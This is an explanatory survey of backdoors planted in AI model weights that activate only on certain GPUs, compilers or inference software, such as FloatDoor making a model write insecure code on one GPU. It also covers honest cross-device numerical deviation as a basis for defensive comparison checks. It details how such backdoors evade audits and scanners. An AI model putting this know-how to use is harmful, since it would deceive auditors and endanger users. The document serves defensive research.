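# Defences against backdoors that activate only on certain hardware: cross-device output checks and tolerance thresholds

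## What is a hardware-conditioned backdoor, and why do devices disagree at all?

A hardware-conditioned backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in an AI model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) that appears only when the model runs on certain hardware. On other hardware, the same model behaves well on the same input. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues built such backdoors into image classifiers in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), and a few months later Loose, Mächtle and colleagues did the same with language models in *FloatDoor* (2026). Loose and colleagues call these backdoors "platform-triggered", where a platform is the device together with the software that runs the model on it.

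Suppose a team downloads an image classifier from a public repository. The engineers test it on the modest GPUs in their development machines (GPUs are the graphics chips on which most large AI models run), find no problems, and deploy it on a faster type of GPU in a data centre. There the model mislabels one image, but it labels the same image correctly when an engineer runs it on a development machine. Repeating both runs gives the same results. The attacker has relied only on the fact that the two types of GPU compute slightly different values from the same weights and input, a difference called a numerical deviation. The weights are the ones the team tested, the image carries no hidden mark, and every chip works as designed. The development machine is the audit platform, where someone tests the model, and the data-centre GPU is the serving platform, where people use it.

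The natural countermeasure is to run the model on both platforms and compare the results. But models without a backdoor also show numerical deviations between platforms, and telling a planted difference from an ordinary one depends on knowing what causes the ordinary ones.

### Rounding, and why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which uses a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a toy format of three decimal digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 should give 1253.4, but that needs five digits, so the result becomes 1250 and the remaining 3.4 is lost.

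Each floating-point addition can lose digits to rounding, and what it loses depends on the numbers being added. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c). In double precision, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first step, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines added four numbers and their negatives, which sum to exactly zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

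Keeping more digits reduces rounding losses, which makes disagreement between devices rarer and smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Single precision, or float32, keeps about seven decimal digits, according to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a manual page for the machine-learning library PyTorch. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formats on sums of three numbers. Changing the order in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 are added alters the bfloat16 result but not the float32 result, while reordering 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 alters both.

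Möller and colleagues show the effect on real devices. They filled a 100-by-100 matrix with the value 0.01 and computed its squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all entries. The exact answer is 1, since each of the 10,000 entries has a square of 0.0001. An NVIDIA A100 returned 0.9999999403953552, while an H100, NVIDIA's next-generation GPU, returned 0.9999990463256836.

Gaps this small are usually measured in units in the last place (ULPs). One ULP is the distance from one floating-point number to the next, and it grows with the size of the number. Just below 1, float32 numbers are 2⁻²⁴ apart, or about 0.00000006, so the A100's answer is one ULP below 1 and the H100's is sixteen ULPs below. In bfloat16, the ULP just below 1 is 65,536 times as large, about 0.004.

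### Why GPUs add in different orders

Almost all the work in a neural network consists of long sums of products, which a GPU computes in pieces. In NVIDIA's description of its standard summation routine, each thread adds up a few elements, groups of threads merge their partial results, larger blocks merge those, and a final step combines the blocks. These additions form a tree, and changing the tree's shape changes where rounding happens.

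Much of that shape comes from software. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, and libraries for matrix multiplication hold many kernels for the same job. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that these kernels differ in the size of the tiles they cut the matrices into and in the number of segments they split each sum into. The library chooses a kernel based on the shape of the matrices and the type of GPU, since the fastest kernel on one device is often not the fastest on another. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same automatic search for the fastest settings on an A100, an L40S and an H100, all three got the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes.

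The remaining differences come from the hardware itself. Modern NVIDIA GPUs have tensor cores, circuits that multiply and add small blocks of numbers in a single instruction, and software cannot change the order of operations within that instruction. On the A100, for example, the tensor core adds eight bfloat16 products to the running total at once, and one instruction chains two of these steps (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) reports that the A100 keeps one more bit than the older V100 when it aligns numbers for addition. It is less clear whether tensor core arithmetic differs between the A100 and the L40S. The same paper reports identical behaviour, while Cooper and colleagues cite other reverse-engineering work that found different arithmetic in the two generations. GPUs also approximate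 exponentials, reciprocals and square roots with built-in lookup tables that vary between architectures, and Cankaya measured results up to two ULPs away from the correctly rounded value.

These differences are mostly repeatable rather than random. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one GPU and got the same bits every time. Cankaya compared separate A100 cards rented from two cloud providers, and they also agreed to the last bit when the software and workload were the same. Real randomness appeared only in certain kernels for models with integer-compressed weights, where partial sums are added in whatever order they arrive. The attack depends on this repeatability. An attacker who rents an A100 can observe the rounding that a victim's A100 will produce, provided the software and the batch size (the number of inputs handled at once, which also affects the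 choice of kernel) are the same.

Two GPU types can also produce identical results by chance. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications on the A100, the L40S and the H100, with identical inputs, float32 arithmetic and NVIDIA's own library. None of the seven gave the same bits on all three GPUs, but the A100 and the H100 matched on three of them and the H100 and the L40S on two, because the library had happened to select the same kernel. A match on one operation is poor evidence that the next will match. According to PyTorch's manual, results may differ between platforms even for bit-identical inputs.

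### From a deviation to a different answer

A classifier's last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each class. A language model's last layer produces a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software then picks the class or token with the highest logit or, if a language model uses random sampling, draws a token with probabilities that depend on the logits. The margin is the gap between the two highest logits.

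For most inputs the margin is far larger than any numerical deviation, so the devices give the same answer despite their different arithmetic. If no logit differs by more than ε between two devices, then the gap between any two logits differs by at most 2ε, so the answer can change only on near-ties, which are inputs with a margin of 2ε or less.

Yuan and colleagues report a case from a language model running in bfloat16. Under one system configuration, the model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that token on. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin was about 0.125 under the first configuration and almost zero under the second. For bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32, 0.125 is exactly one ULP, and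 the gaps between the logits of the other listed tokens are the same in both cases. It looks as if the logit of "know" fell by one ULP relative to the rest, which was enough to change the model's top choice.

Möller and colleagues have a compact notation for this. They write the model's output as f(x; h), where x is the input, h is the hardware and the result is the full list of logits. The label the model assigns is the position of the largest logit:

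F(x; h) = arg maxᵢ f(x; h)ᵢ

Two devices h₁ and h₂ show a label disagreement on the input x when

F(x; h₁) ≠ F(x; h₂).

Loose and colleagues use nearly the same notation, with the whole platform in place of h. For a language model, the "label" is the next token, and one disagreement can change everything after it because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input.

Because of the extra argument h, a trained model is in practice a family of very similar functions, one per platform, rather than a single function f(x). A test result from one platform therefore may not hold on another. In a model without a backdoor, label disagreements between platforms occur on inputs that happen to be near-ties. An attacker can choose where they occur, either by moving the model's decision boundary right up to a chosen input, as Möller and colleagues do, or by training the model to amplify the deviation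 between platforms into an internal signal that switches its behaviour, as Loose and colleagues do.

### Who can mount the attack, and what they must know

The attacker has to change the weights before the victim deploys the model. Möller and colleagues mention that an attacker could do this by breaking into the supply chain, being the model's provider, or uploading a doctored copy to a public platform such as Hugging Face. The attack does not require access to the victim's machines while the model runs. The doctored model must otherwise perform as well as normal, or the victim would reject it.

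Knowledge of the victim's hardware is the more unusual requirement. In Möller and colleagues' scenario, the attacker knows that the victim uses different devices for development and production, and aims the error at the production devices. Loose and colleagues describe an attacker who knows which model the victim will deploy, has access to an instance of the target platform, and has at least one other platform on which the model should stay harmless. That other platform may represent an auditor's machine or users the attacker wants to leave alone.

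An attacker can easily get access to the common GPU types, since anyone can rent them, but finding out which type a particular victim uses may take some work. Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, showed that a model's outputs contain information about the GPU that produced them. With access to the model's internals, their method told GPU types apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. With only inputs and outputs, it did at best about three times as well as guessing. An outsider probing a live service usually has only inputs and outputs, so the method gives an attacker a helpful but not very reliable clue. But companies often announce what hardware they buy, and an attacker who uploads a model for anyone to download can target a popular GPU and wait for someone to run the model on it.

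When the engineer replays the bad image on the development machine, the computation is F(x; h) with the development GPU as h, and the attacker has arranged for that value to be the correct label. Each replay performs the same additions in the same order, so a hundred replays reveal no more than one. A conventional backdoor is easier to investigate because it responds to a pattern in the input, such as a small coloured square, so a saved copy of the input will set it off on any machine. Here the trigger is the data-centre device, which the engineer is not using. Loose and colleagues describe this as a gap between time of check and time of use, a term from computer security for a system that changes between inspection and use. In their version the backdoor does not depend on a particular input, so the serving platform may give bad answers to many prompts while the audit platform gives good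 answers to the same ones.

Replaying the input on the serving GPU should reproduce the error, but the engineer may still miss it, because a busy server groups requests into batches whose size varies with the load, and a different batch size can change the rounding. Even if the error recurs, the engineer could attribute it to ordinary rounding differences, since models without a backdoor also sometimes change their output when the top scores are nearly tied.

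### Tampered chips are a different problem

In a separate line of attacks, the hardware itself is malicious. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, in *Evil from Within*, hid a dormant circuit, called a hardware Trojan, in a commercial design for an AI accelerator. Once programmed, it replaced 30 of a traffic-sign model's parameters (0.069%) as they streamed into the chip, so that the model classified a stop sign bearing a trigger pattern as a right-of-way sign. The attack left the model file and the software outside the chip unchanged. *HAMLOCK*, by Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), divides the attack between the model and the chip. Slight changes to the weights cause up to three neurons to fire unusually strongly when the trigger is in the image, and a malicious circuit detects this and forces the wrong label. The attacker is at the chip's foundry or design house and targets custom chips for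 small devices; commercial GPUs and CPUs are outside the paper's scope. A hardware-conditioned backdoor doesn't require access to the chip's design or manufacture. It is entirely in the weights and runs on unmodified chips, so inspecting the chips would not reveal it.

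## What do the known attacks do, and what traces do they leave?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, four research groups published backdoors that depend on the platform. Defenders can most usefully sort them by the inputs that activate them. Möller and colleagues' backdoor affects one input that the attacker picks in advance, while Loose and colleagues' FloatDoor can affect any prompt. The other two need both a trigger in the input and a change in the software that runs the model. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes DcL-BD, which is mainly for image classifiers, and *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Optimization Backdoor, which is for language models.

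Someone who runs the same model on two platforms can compare its answers, the logits behind them, or the activations (the intermediate values each layer passes to the next). How much each comparison reveals depends on the attack.

### One chosen input at a near-tie

The attack by Möller and colleagues makes two labels nearly tie on one chosen picture, so that the ordinary numerical deviation between two GPUs can decide which label the model outputs. It also slightly changes how the model's sums round, for example by reordering weights in a way that would make no difference in exact arithmetic. On a vision transformer, the near-tie alone made two GPUs disagree in 56% of attempts, and the rounding changes raised this to 96%.

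The tests covered five NVIDIA set-ups: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 in MIG mode, which divides one card into several virtual ones. The three models were ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and the vision transformer, all of which classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. For each pair of GPUs, Möller and colleagues made 100 attempts, each with a fresh copy of the model and a new randomly chosen photograph. An attempt succeeded if the two GPUs gave that photograph different labels.

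In float32, the vision transformer's average success rate was between 94% and 98%, depending on the GPU. EfficientNet reached 100% on every pair, and ResNet did so on every pair except the plain A100 and the A100 in MIG mode, which computed identical bits and so left the attacker no deviation to exploit. In float16 and bfloat16, all three models reached 99.75% or more, again except for ResNet on that pair. The published averages there imply two or three successes per hundred attempts, so the two set-ups did not match perfectly in the 16-bit formats. The smaller deviations of float32 gave hardly any protection, presumably because an attacker can shrink the margin to suit them.

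The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an accuracy test is unlikely to reveal the change. However, the attack can affect only a few pictures per model. When Möller and colleagues put several unrelated target pictures into one model, the success rate fell with each addition. It stayed above 50% for up to four pictures, and with five the attack no longer worked. Each target needs its own near-tie, and the weight changes that create one can disturb another. A test set of many thousands of pictures will therefore probably not contain an affected one, unless the attacker happened to choose one from that set.

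A defender who has the picture can find a trace on a single device, because the model's two highest logits for that picture are almost tied. This is weak evidence by itself, since every classifier has near-ties on some inputs.

The activations look less promising. To find where the two GPUs' results diverge, Möller and colleagues ran the first layers of a backdoored model on one GPU, copied the activations to the other, and finished the computation there, repeating this for every layer. In ResNet and EfficientNet, the difference between the two competing logits changed from layer to layer, much like a random walk, until it crossed zero. In an example from the vision transformer, most of the shift came from the first layer. But the attack does not depend on that layer, since some pairs of GPUs compute it identically and the success rate is no lower on them. Confining all weight changes to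 the first layer lowered success only from 96% to 95%, so the altered weights do not have to be where the deviations arise. The paper gives the differences in its layer-by-layer traces on a normalised scale, so they cannot be compared in size with those of a model without a backdoor. Ordinary deviations are often enough for the attack, though, so a comparison of activations would probably find nothing unusual.

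The same idea works on language models. As a first step towards their main attack, Wang and colleagues built a version that targets a single input, and compared runs with PyTorch's optimising compiler switched on and off. They used four models with between one and three billion parameters and four tasks with two possible answers each, and attacked ten inputs for each combination of model and task. All ten attacks succeeded in 13 of the 16 combinations, and eight or nine succeeded in the other three. This version was easier to notice because accuracy on other inputs fell in most combinations, in one case from 100% to about 80%. An ordinary accuracy test would detect a loss of that size if the defender knew the original model's score.

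### Any input, through an enlarged internal difference

Loose and colleagues first compared the activations of an unmodified language model, Qwen3-4B, on 23 platforms, including NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs, Apple computers and several server CPUs. Small differences appeared from the first layers onward, and only two pairs of platforms matched throughout.

FloatDoor changes the weights in two groups of layers. The lower group enlarges the difference between platforms at the token that marks the start of the model's answer, until the activations there differ consistently from one platform to another. The upper group uses that difference to produce the output the attacker has assigned to each platform. The finished model has the same architecture as the original, so an inspector would find no extra component.

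In their first demonstration, Loose and colleagues made the model begin every answer with an invisible character, a different one for each platform. They tested this on five groups of platforms. The table shows the average difference in activations just before the altered layers and again six layers later, and the share of answers to new prompts that began with the right character.

| Platforms | Difference before the altered layers | Difference six layers later | Correct character |
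|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200, Alibaba Yitian-710 (CPU) | 0.012 | 0.073 | 96% |
| NVIDIA H200, NVIDIA A100 | 0.0077 | 0.075 | 99% |
| NVIDIA H200, NVIDIA H100 | 0.0069 | 0.038 | 92% |
| NVIDIA H200, Google TPU, AWS Graviton (CPU) | 0.0074 | 0.19 | 98% |
| NVIDIA H200, NVIDIA A100, NVIDIA DGX Spark | 0.011 | 0.88 | 95% |

The difference grew between five-fold and eighty-fold over those six layers. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the difference also increases from layer to layer in an unmodified model. The consistency of the difference is more informative than its size. A simple linear test on the activations identified the platform for nearly all of 1,000 new prompts in four of the groups, and for 87% in the group with three NVIDIA devices. The H200 and the H100, which belong to the same GPU generation, were the hardest to tell apart, but 92% of answers still contained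 the right character.

Loose and colleagues do not report logit margins for these answers, but the model probably gives one character a clearly higher logit on one platform and a different character an equally clear lead elsewhere. If the top characters were nearly tied each time, the model could hardly get the character right on 92% to 99% of unfamiliar prompts.

A person reading the answers would notice nothing unusual, and scores on the standard benchmarks MMLU and HellaSwag stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. A program that compared the raw tokens from two platforms would find a different first token on nearly every prompt. Loose and colleagues did not test this comparison as a defence, but the expected result follows from the marker's accuracy.

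The second demonstration is closer to what a real attacker might want. It made a larger model, Qwen3-8B, write insecure code on the A100 but mostly secure code on the H200, which stood in for the auditor's machine. The test used difficult Python tasks on which unmodified models also make security mistakes. CodeQL, a program that searches code for vulnerabilities, found them in 49.0% of the answers written on the A100. On the H200 it found them in 15.7%, compared with 11.8% for the model before the final stage of the attack. Benchmark scores changed by less than two points.

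These percentages fit a test of 17 tasks run three times, with 25 vulnerable answers out of 51 on the A100 and 8 out of 51 on the H200. The gap is large, but the threefold ratio is only approximate because the numbers are so small. An auditor who worked only on the H200 would see a rise of about four percentage points and would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

Running the same prompts on both machines would help, but the result is harder to interpret than with the invisible character. Models without a backdoor can also write different code on two platforms, so someone has to check whether one version is less safe than the other. The defender also has to include coding tasks in which a security mistake is possible, because this backdoor would not affect answers to history questions.

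### An input trigger plus a compiler or an optimisation

The remaining attacks can work on a single chip because the software changes between testing and use. Before deployment, teams often pass a model through a compiler, a program that turns it into faster code for a particular device. Compilers commonly merge neighbouring operations. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a compiler replaces (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1, followed by a division by the square root of 1, with 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic but round differently. A team that tests the original model and deploys the compiled one is therefore using different platforms for auditing and serving, just as if it had switched GPUs.

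DcL-BD adds a conventional trigger, which in most of the tests is a small square in the corner of the image. When the trigger is present, certain values in an early layer are just below a threshold in the original model and just above it in the compiled model. Values above the threshold cause the later layers to output the attacker's label. Without the trigger, the values stay below the threshold in both versions.

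Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU, for 36 combinations in all. Before compilation, the classifiers gave images with the square the attacker's label 0.6% to 10.8% of the time, which is close to guessing because they had 10 to 200 classes. After compilation, they did so 96.6% to 100% of the time. The attack also worked with two other compilers and on four text classifiers, where the trigger was a fixed sentence or code comment and the success rate rose to 99%.

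On clean images, the original and compiled versions of each backdoored model agreed at least 99.91% of the time. For models without a backdoor, the lowest agreement was 99.94%. Both figures come from test sets of around 10,000 images, so the gap of 0.03 percentage points is about three images. Comparing labels on ordinary test images would therefore give a defender almost no evidence of a backdoor, even with exactly the right compiler. Four existing backdoor scanners also found nothing suspicious in the uncompiled models. The only visible side effect was a modest loss of accuracy, about three percentage points at worst and usually less.

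An attacker who prepares a model for one compiler may also succeed with another. One classifier that Chen and colleagues prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU reached 100% attack success under every compiler and device they tried, but the backdoors in others worked only in some settings. The attacker can also confine the backdoor to a single compiler.

Chen and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with. They took 100 of the most downloaded image models on Hugging Face and used optimisation to search for images on which the two highest logits were nearly equal. In 31 of the models, they found a pattern of pixels that made the compiled model's label differ from the original's at least 80% of the time, even with random values in the rest of the image. The patterns were large and would not turn up in a normal photograph. Still, a label that changes with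 compilation does not prove that a backdoor was planted, at least when someone may have crafted the input.

The Universal Optimization Backdoor attacks language models by combining a trigger, which is a fixed string of text, with a change of software. The audit platform runs the model in PyTorch's eager mode, which carries out operations one at a time in program order, and the serving platform uses one of three optimisations. Wang and colleagues tested seven models with one to eight billion parameters on four tasks: judging the sentiment of a film review, approving a medical treatment, approving a robot's action, and choosing a software tool. Each task had two possible answers and 80 test examples.

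The strength of the attack depended on the optimisation:

- With Inductor, the compiler built into PyTorch, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in 85.1% of cases, against about 11% in eager mode.
- With 8-bit quantization, which rounds the weights to a much coarser format, it did so in 95.4% of cases, against about 4% in eager mode.
- With CUDA Graphs, which records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it to save time, the figures were 61.7% and about 41%.

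The CUDA Graphs result is weak. Random guessing between the two possible answers would give the attacker's answer half the time, and the trigger often worked in eager mode too, where it was supposed to do nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that replaying the same operations does not change the arithmetic, so any deviation has to come from other changes that accompany the recording. The quantization result is strong but belongs to a related class of attack, because quantization changes the weights rather than the order of the sums. *ReQOR* (2026) calls such attacks quantization-conditioned backdoors, and researchers study them separately. The Inductor result is the closest parallel to a change of GPU.

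Even the Inductor figures need careful reading. On the medical task, one of the small Llama models gave the attacker's answer to every input with the trigger before anyone had altered it, because it approved nearly every treatment. In such a case, a high success rate is weak evidence of a working backdoor unless the model also gives the right answer in eager mode. Averaged over the four tasks, the altered models still gave the right answer in eager mode on 72% to 98% of inputs with the trigger, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the chance variation is unknown. Another example is meant to show a model refusing a harmful request in eager mode and complying after compilation, but it is unconvincing because the eager-mode answer opens with a refusal and then complies.

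On inputs without the trigger, the altered models were almost always right, with or without Inductor. In a check on one Llama model, the attacker's answer appeared only when the input contained the trigger and the model had the altered weights. With both present, it appeared in 63.7% of cases after compilation and never in eager mode.

Inside the model, the trace is clear but appears only in the late layers. Wang and colleagues gave four models inputs with the trigger and measured the gap between the logits of the two answers at each layer. The eager and compiled runs were nearly identical in the early and middle layers. They separated sharply near the altered layers towards the end, and the gap then widened, so the final answers were not near-ties. A defender who compared late-layer activations or logits would almost certainly notice the difference, but would first need an input that contains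 the trigger.

The attack can still work when the victim's serving software differs from the attacker's, but it is less reliable. Wang and colleagues took models prepared for Inductor and ran them in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The average success rate fell from 85.1% to 55.3%, though the rate was still at least 50% in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Qwen2.5-3B kept high success rates on three of the four tasks, while Llama-3.2-3B lost most of the malicious behaviour. Smaller changes, such as a different prompt template, a larger batch size or a different trigger position, shifted one model's success rate from 74% to between 58% and 83%.

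### What each type would show in a comparison

None of the four papers tests a cross-device check as a defence. In the table, "inferred" means that no paper reports the quantity and that the entry follows from how the attack works or from related measurements.

| | One chosen input | Any input | Input trigger plus compiler or optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | Möller and colleagues' attack; Wang and colleagues' one-input version | FloatDoor | DcL-BD; Universal Optimization Backdoor |
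| Inputs affected | One picture, or up to about four with less success; one prompt in the language-model version | Any prompt for the invisible character; coding tasks for the insecure code | Any input that contains the trigger |
| Margin at the moment of failure | Almost zero | Probably large (inferred) | Large for the Universal Optimization Backdoor with Inductor; probably large for DcL-BD (inferred) |
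| Internal divergence between platforms | Probably ordinary (inferred) | Enlarged and consistent from prompt to prompt | Enlarged when the trigger is present; probably close to ordinary without it (inferred) |
| Would an ordinary test input show it if run on both platforms? | No, unless it happens to be the chosen input (inferred) | Yes for the invisible character, if the check compares raw tokens; for insecure code, only if the test includes suitable tasks and someone examines the answers (inferred) | No; for DcL-BD, labels on clean images agree about as often as in an honest model |

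## How much do honest models differ between devices?

A check that compares two platforms will also find differences in models that nobody has tampered with. These differences cause false alarms, at a rate that depends heavily on what the check compares. Between two types of GPU, the exact bits of the logits usually differ. A single label or token rarely differs, but a long generated answer often does, because one changed token is enough to make it different. Benchmark scores tend to move little when only the GPU changes, but can move a lot when the serving software changes too.

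### Image classifiers on 75 platforms

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme made the first broad measurement in 2023, in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*. They ran three image classifiers in the TensorFlow library on 64 CPU platforms and 11 GPU platforms. For the same model and image, the 75 platforms produced up to 26 different lists of class probabilities. The CPUs formed 3 to 16 groups, depending on the model, with identical results within each group, while no two GPUs gave the same list.

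On CPUs, the result depended on the number of cores and on the processor's vector instructions, which handle several numbers at once and so affect the order of addition. With more cores, each core gets a smaller share of the work, which eventually becomes too small for the widest vector instructions. Nine processor generations gave five different results with two cores each, but only three with 16 or more. Two rented machines with the same type of processor can therefore give different results if one has more cores.

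On GPUs, the main cause of variation between runs was the choice of algorithm for convolution, the operation that accounts for most of the computation in these classifiers. TensorFlow timed each available algorithm once, just before the first run, and kept the fastest. A chance delay could change which one it chose, and so change the output, even if each algorithm's arithmetic was repeatable. On one P100 GPU, 33 runs of the same model on the same image gave four different results. Across the study, 39 of 99 GPU outputs varied from run to run.

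Schlögl and colleagues nevertheless report that labels rarely changed on natural images, and test accuracy did not reveal the deviations. Chen and colleagues tested compilers on honest classifiers. If devices disagree about as often as those compilers did, comparing labels would raise at most about six false alarms per 10,000 clean images.

Whether two platforms produce bit-identical outputs seems to depend on the shape of the computation and hardly at all on the weights and inputs. Schlögl and colleagues ran one convolution layer with twelve combinations of real and random weights and inputs, and the CPUs fell into the same groups every time. If this holds more widely, a defender could use an honest model of the same architecture to identify these groups. Comparing two platforms within a group would be pointless, because their outputs would also be bit-identical on a backdoored model.

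The number of groups also depends on the numerical format. On 14 CPU set-ups, one classifier gave nine different results in float32 but only three in float16, presumably because coarser rounding often turns two slightly different values into the same number. When the values still differ after rounding, though, the gap between them is larger. For language models the size of the gap matters more, and 16-bit formats make disagreement much more common.

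### Language models: rare at each token, common over an answer

Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on an A100, an L40S and an H100 with identical software. The models answered questions from four maths and science benchmarks in bfloat16 with greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of the answers differed between at least two of the GPUs, with a median of about 85%. A check that flagged every difference in the text would therefore flag most honest answers.

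Individual tokens are far more stable. Over 2.6 million generated tokens, the median margin was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, while changing the GPU typically shifted it by only 0.063. About 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1. At the point where two answers first diverged, the median margin was 0.125, the same as in Yuan and colleagues' example with "know" and "have".

These figures allow a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. For small margins, the share of tokens with a margin below some value x is about ρx, where ρ is between 0.06 and 0.17. A shift of size Δ changes the token if the margin is smaller than Δ and the shift goes in the direction that closes the gap, which it does about half the time. The chance of a change at any one token is then

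p ≈ ½ρΔ,

and the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ.

With ρ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.063, p is about 0.3%. An answer of 10 tokens would diverge about 3% of the time, one of 100 tokens 27%, and one of 1,000 tokens 96%. Cooper and colleagues did this calculation more fully, using the whole range of shifts, and their predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rate. The estimate is therefore good enough to show how quickly the divergence rate rises with length, but a defender should measure the actual rate.

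The formula also puts a number on the benefit of extra precision: deviations that are ten times smaller make changed tokens ten times rarer.

A language model reads its own earlier output, so after the first token that differs between platforms, each platform continues a different text. The logits at the next position can then differ by any amount, and the difference doesn't measure the effect of rounding. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues measured deviations only up to the first changed token. A defender could avoid this problem by giving both platforms the same fixed text and comparing the logits at each position.

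All these rates are for ordinary prompts, and someone who searches for prompts that cause disagreement will find much more of it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, searched for prompt endings that would make an untampered model refuse a harmful request in one numerical format and comply in another. They succeeded in 84% of cases on average between bfloat16 and float16.

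### What changes the score

Two texts can diverge and still reach the same answer, so benchmark scores vary much less than the texts behind them. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. One was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, over 90% of its bfloat16 outputs diverged somewhere across the set-ups, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

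On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of nine percentage points, which is less than three problems. The lengths of its answers varied more, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens for the same problem. For the two models that don't write long chains of thought, the standard deviation in length was between 100 and 220 tokens.

The table separates the sources of variation as far as the measurements allow. Some of its results come from *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026), which compared inference engines, the programs that load a language model and generate text with it. The study ran five models on one H100 in five popular engines and used Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems, and GPQA is a set of 198 difficult science questions.

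| What changes | Logits or probabilities | Generated text | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU type | Typical margin shift of 0.063 in bfloat16 | 31% to 100% of answers differ | Usually less than one point on GSM8K | Cooper and colleagues; score from Pape and colleagues |
| Batch | Margin changes at 1% to 5% of tokens when the other requests in the batch change | Up to 25% of answers differ | Usually about half a point or less on GSM8K when the batch size goes from one to four | Cooper and colleagues; score from Pape and colleagues |
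| Number of GPUs that share the model | Probabilities tend to vary more with four GPUs than with two | Not separated from other causes | Not separated from other causes | Yuan and colleagues |
| Caching of earlier computations, within one engine | Small changes from a different order of addition | Can diverge | Up to 3.5 points on GPQA, often much less | Pape and colleagues |
| Inference engine, with its default settings | Mostly small before the texts diverge | Final answer differs on up to 27% of questions | Up to 16.6 points | Pape and colleagues |
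| Numerical format, from bfloat16 to float32 | Much smaller deviations between set-ups | Share of diverging answers falls from over 90% to 2.2% | Standard deviation on AIME falls from nine points to zero | Yuan and colleagues |

A model's total score can stay steady even when many of its answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared individual answers as well as scores across five frameworks for running language models. Where many answers changed between right and wrong, the number of changes was almost always larger than the difference in score. A defender who compares only total scores would therefore miss most disagreements, whether harmless or planted by an attacker.

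### Settings that look like hardware noise

Rounding explains little of the largest differences in the table. In the 16.6-point case, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K in the Transformers library and 61.9% in the Ollama engine. Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to two defaults. Ollama added an extra token at the start of the prompt, even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and it penalised repeated words, which hurts a model that has to repeat numbers and phrases as it reasons. Removing the token raised the score by about 7 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by about 12.

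Besides the effects on maths, the same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safety training) varied by 8.9 points between engines. If a model is less safe on one platform than on another, a backdoor is only one possible explanation.

After Pape and colleagues aligned the settings, rounding differences still shifted some scores by a few points in either direction. One difference came from how the LMDeploy engine breaks ties. When two tokens had exactly the same float16 logit, LMDeploy's parallel code picked whichever finished first, whereas PyTorch always picks the token with the lower ID. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule changed one GPQA score by 3.5 points, or seven questions, and had little or no effect elsewhere.

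Masoudian and colleagues tried to measure how much of the variation comes from the framework itself. They tested three small models on six benchmarks, first with greedy decoding and then with more and more of each framework's default settings. The variance between frameworks under greedy decoding was about 39% of the variance with all defaults. Arithmetic accounts for at most that share, and probably well under it. LangChain ran the same copy of the model on the same engine as the reference, but it formatted the prompts differently, which moved one model's scores by an average of five points.

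Another of their results may have a similar cause. With greedy decoding, the engine vLLM matched the reference almost perfectly on the Llama and Gemma models but differed by an average of 2.5 points on the Qwen model. Masoudian and colleagues attribute the difference to vLLM's different kernels, but it could also come from a repetition penalty. According to their list of default settings, the reference applies a penalty of 1.1 for Qwen and vLLM applies none, while neither applies one for the other two models. The settings they list for greedy decoding do not include the penalty, so the mismatch may have carried over to those tests.

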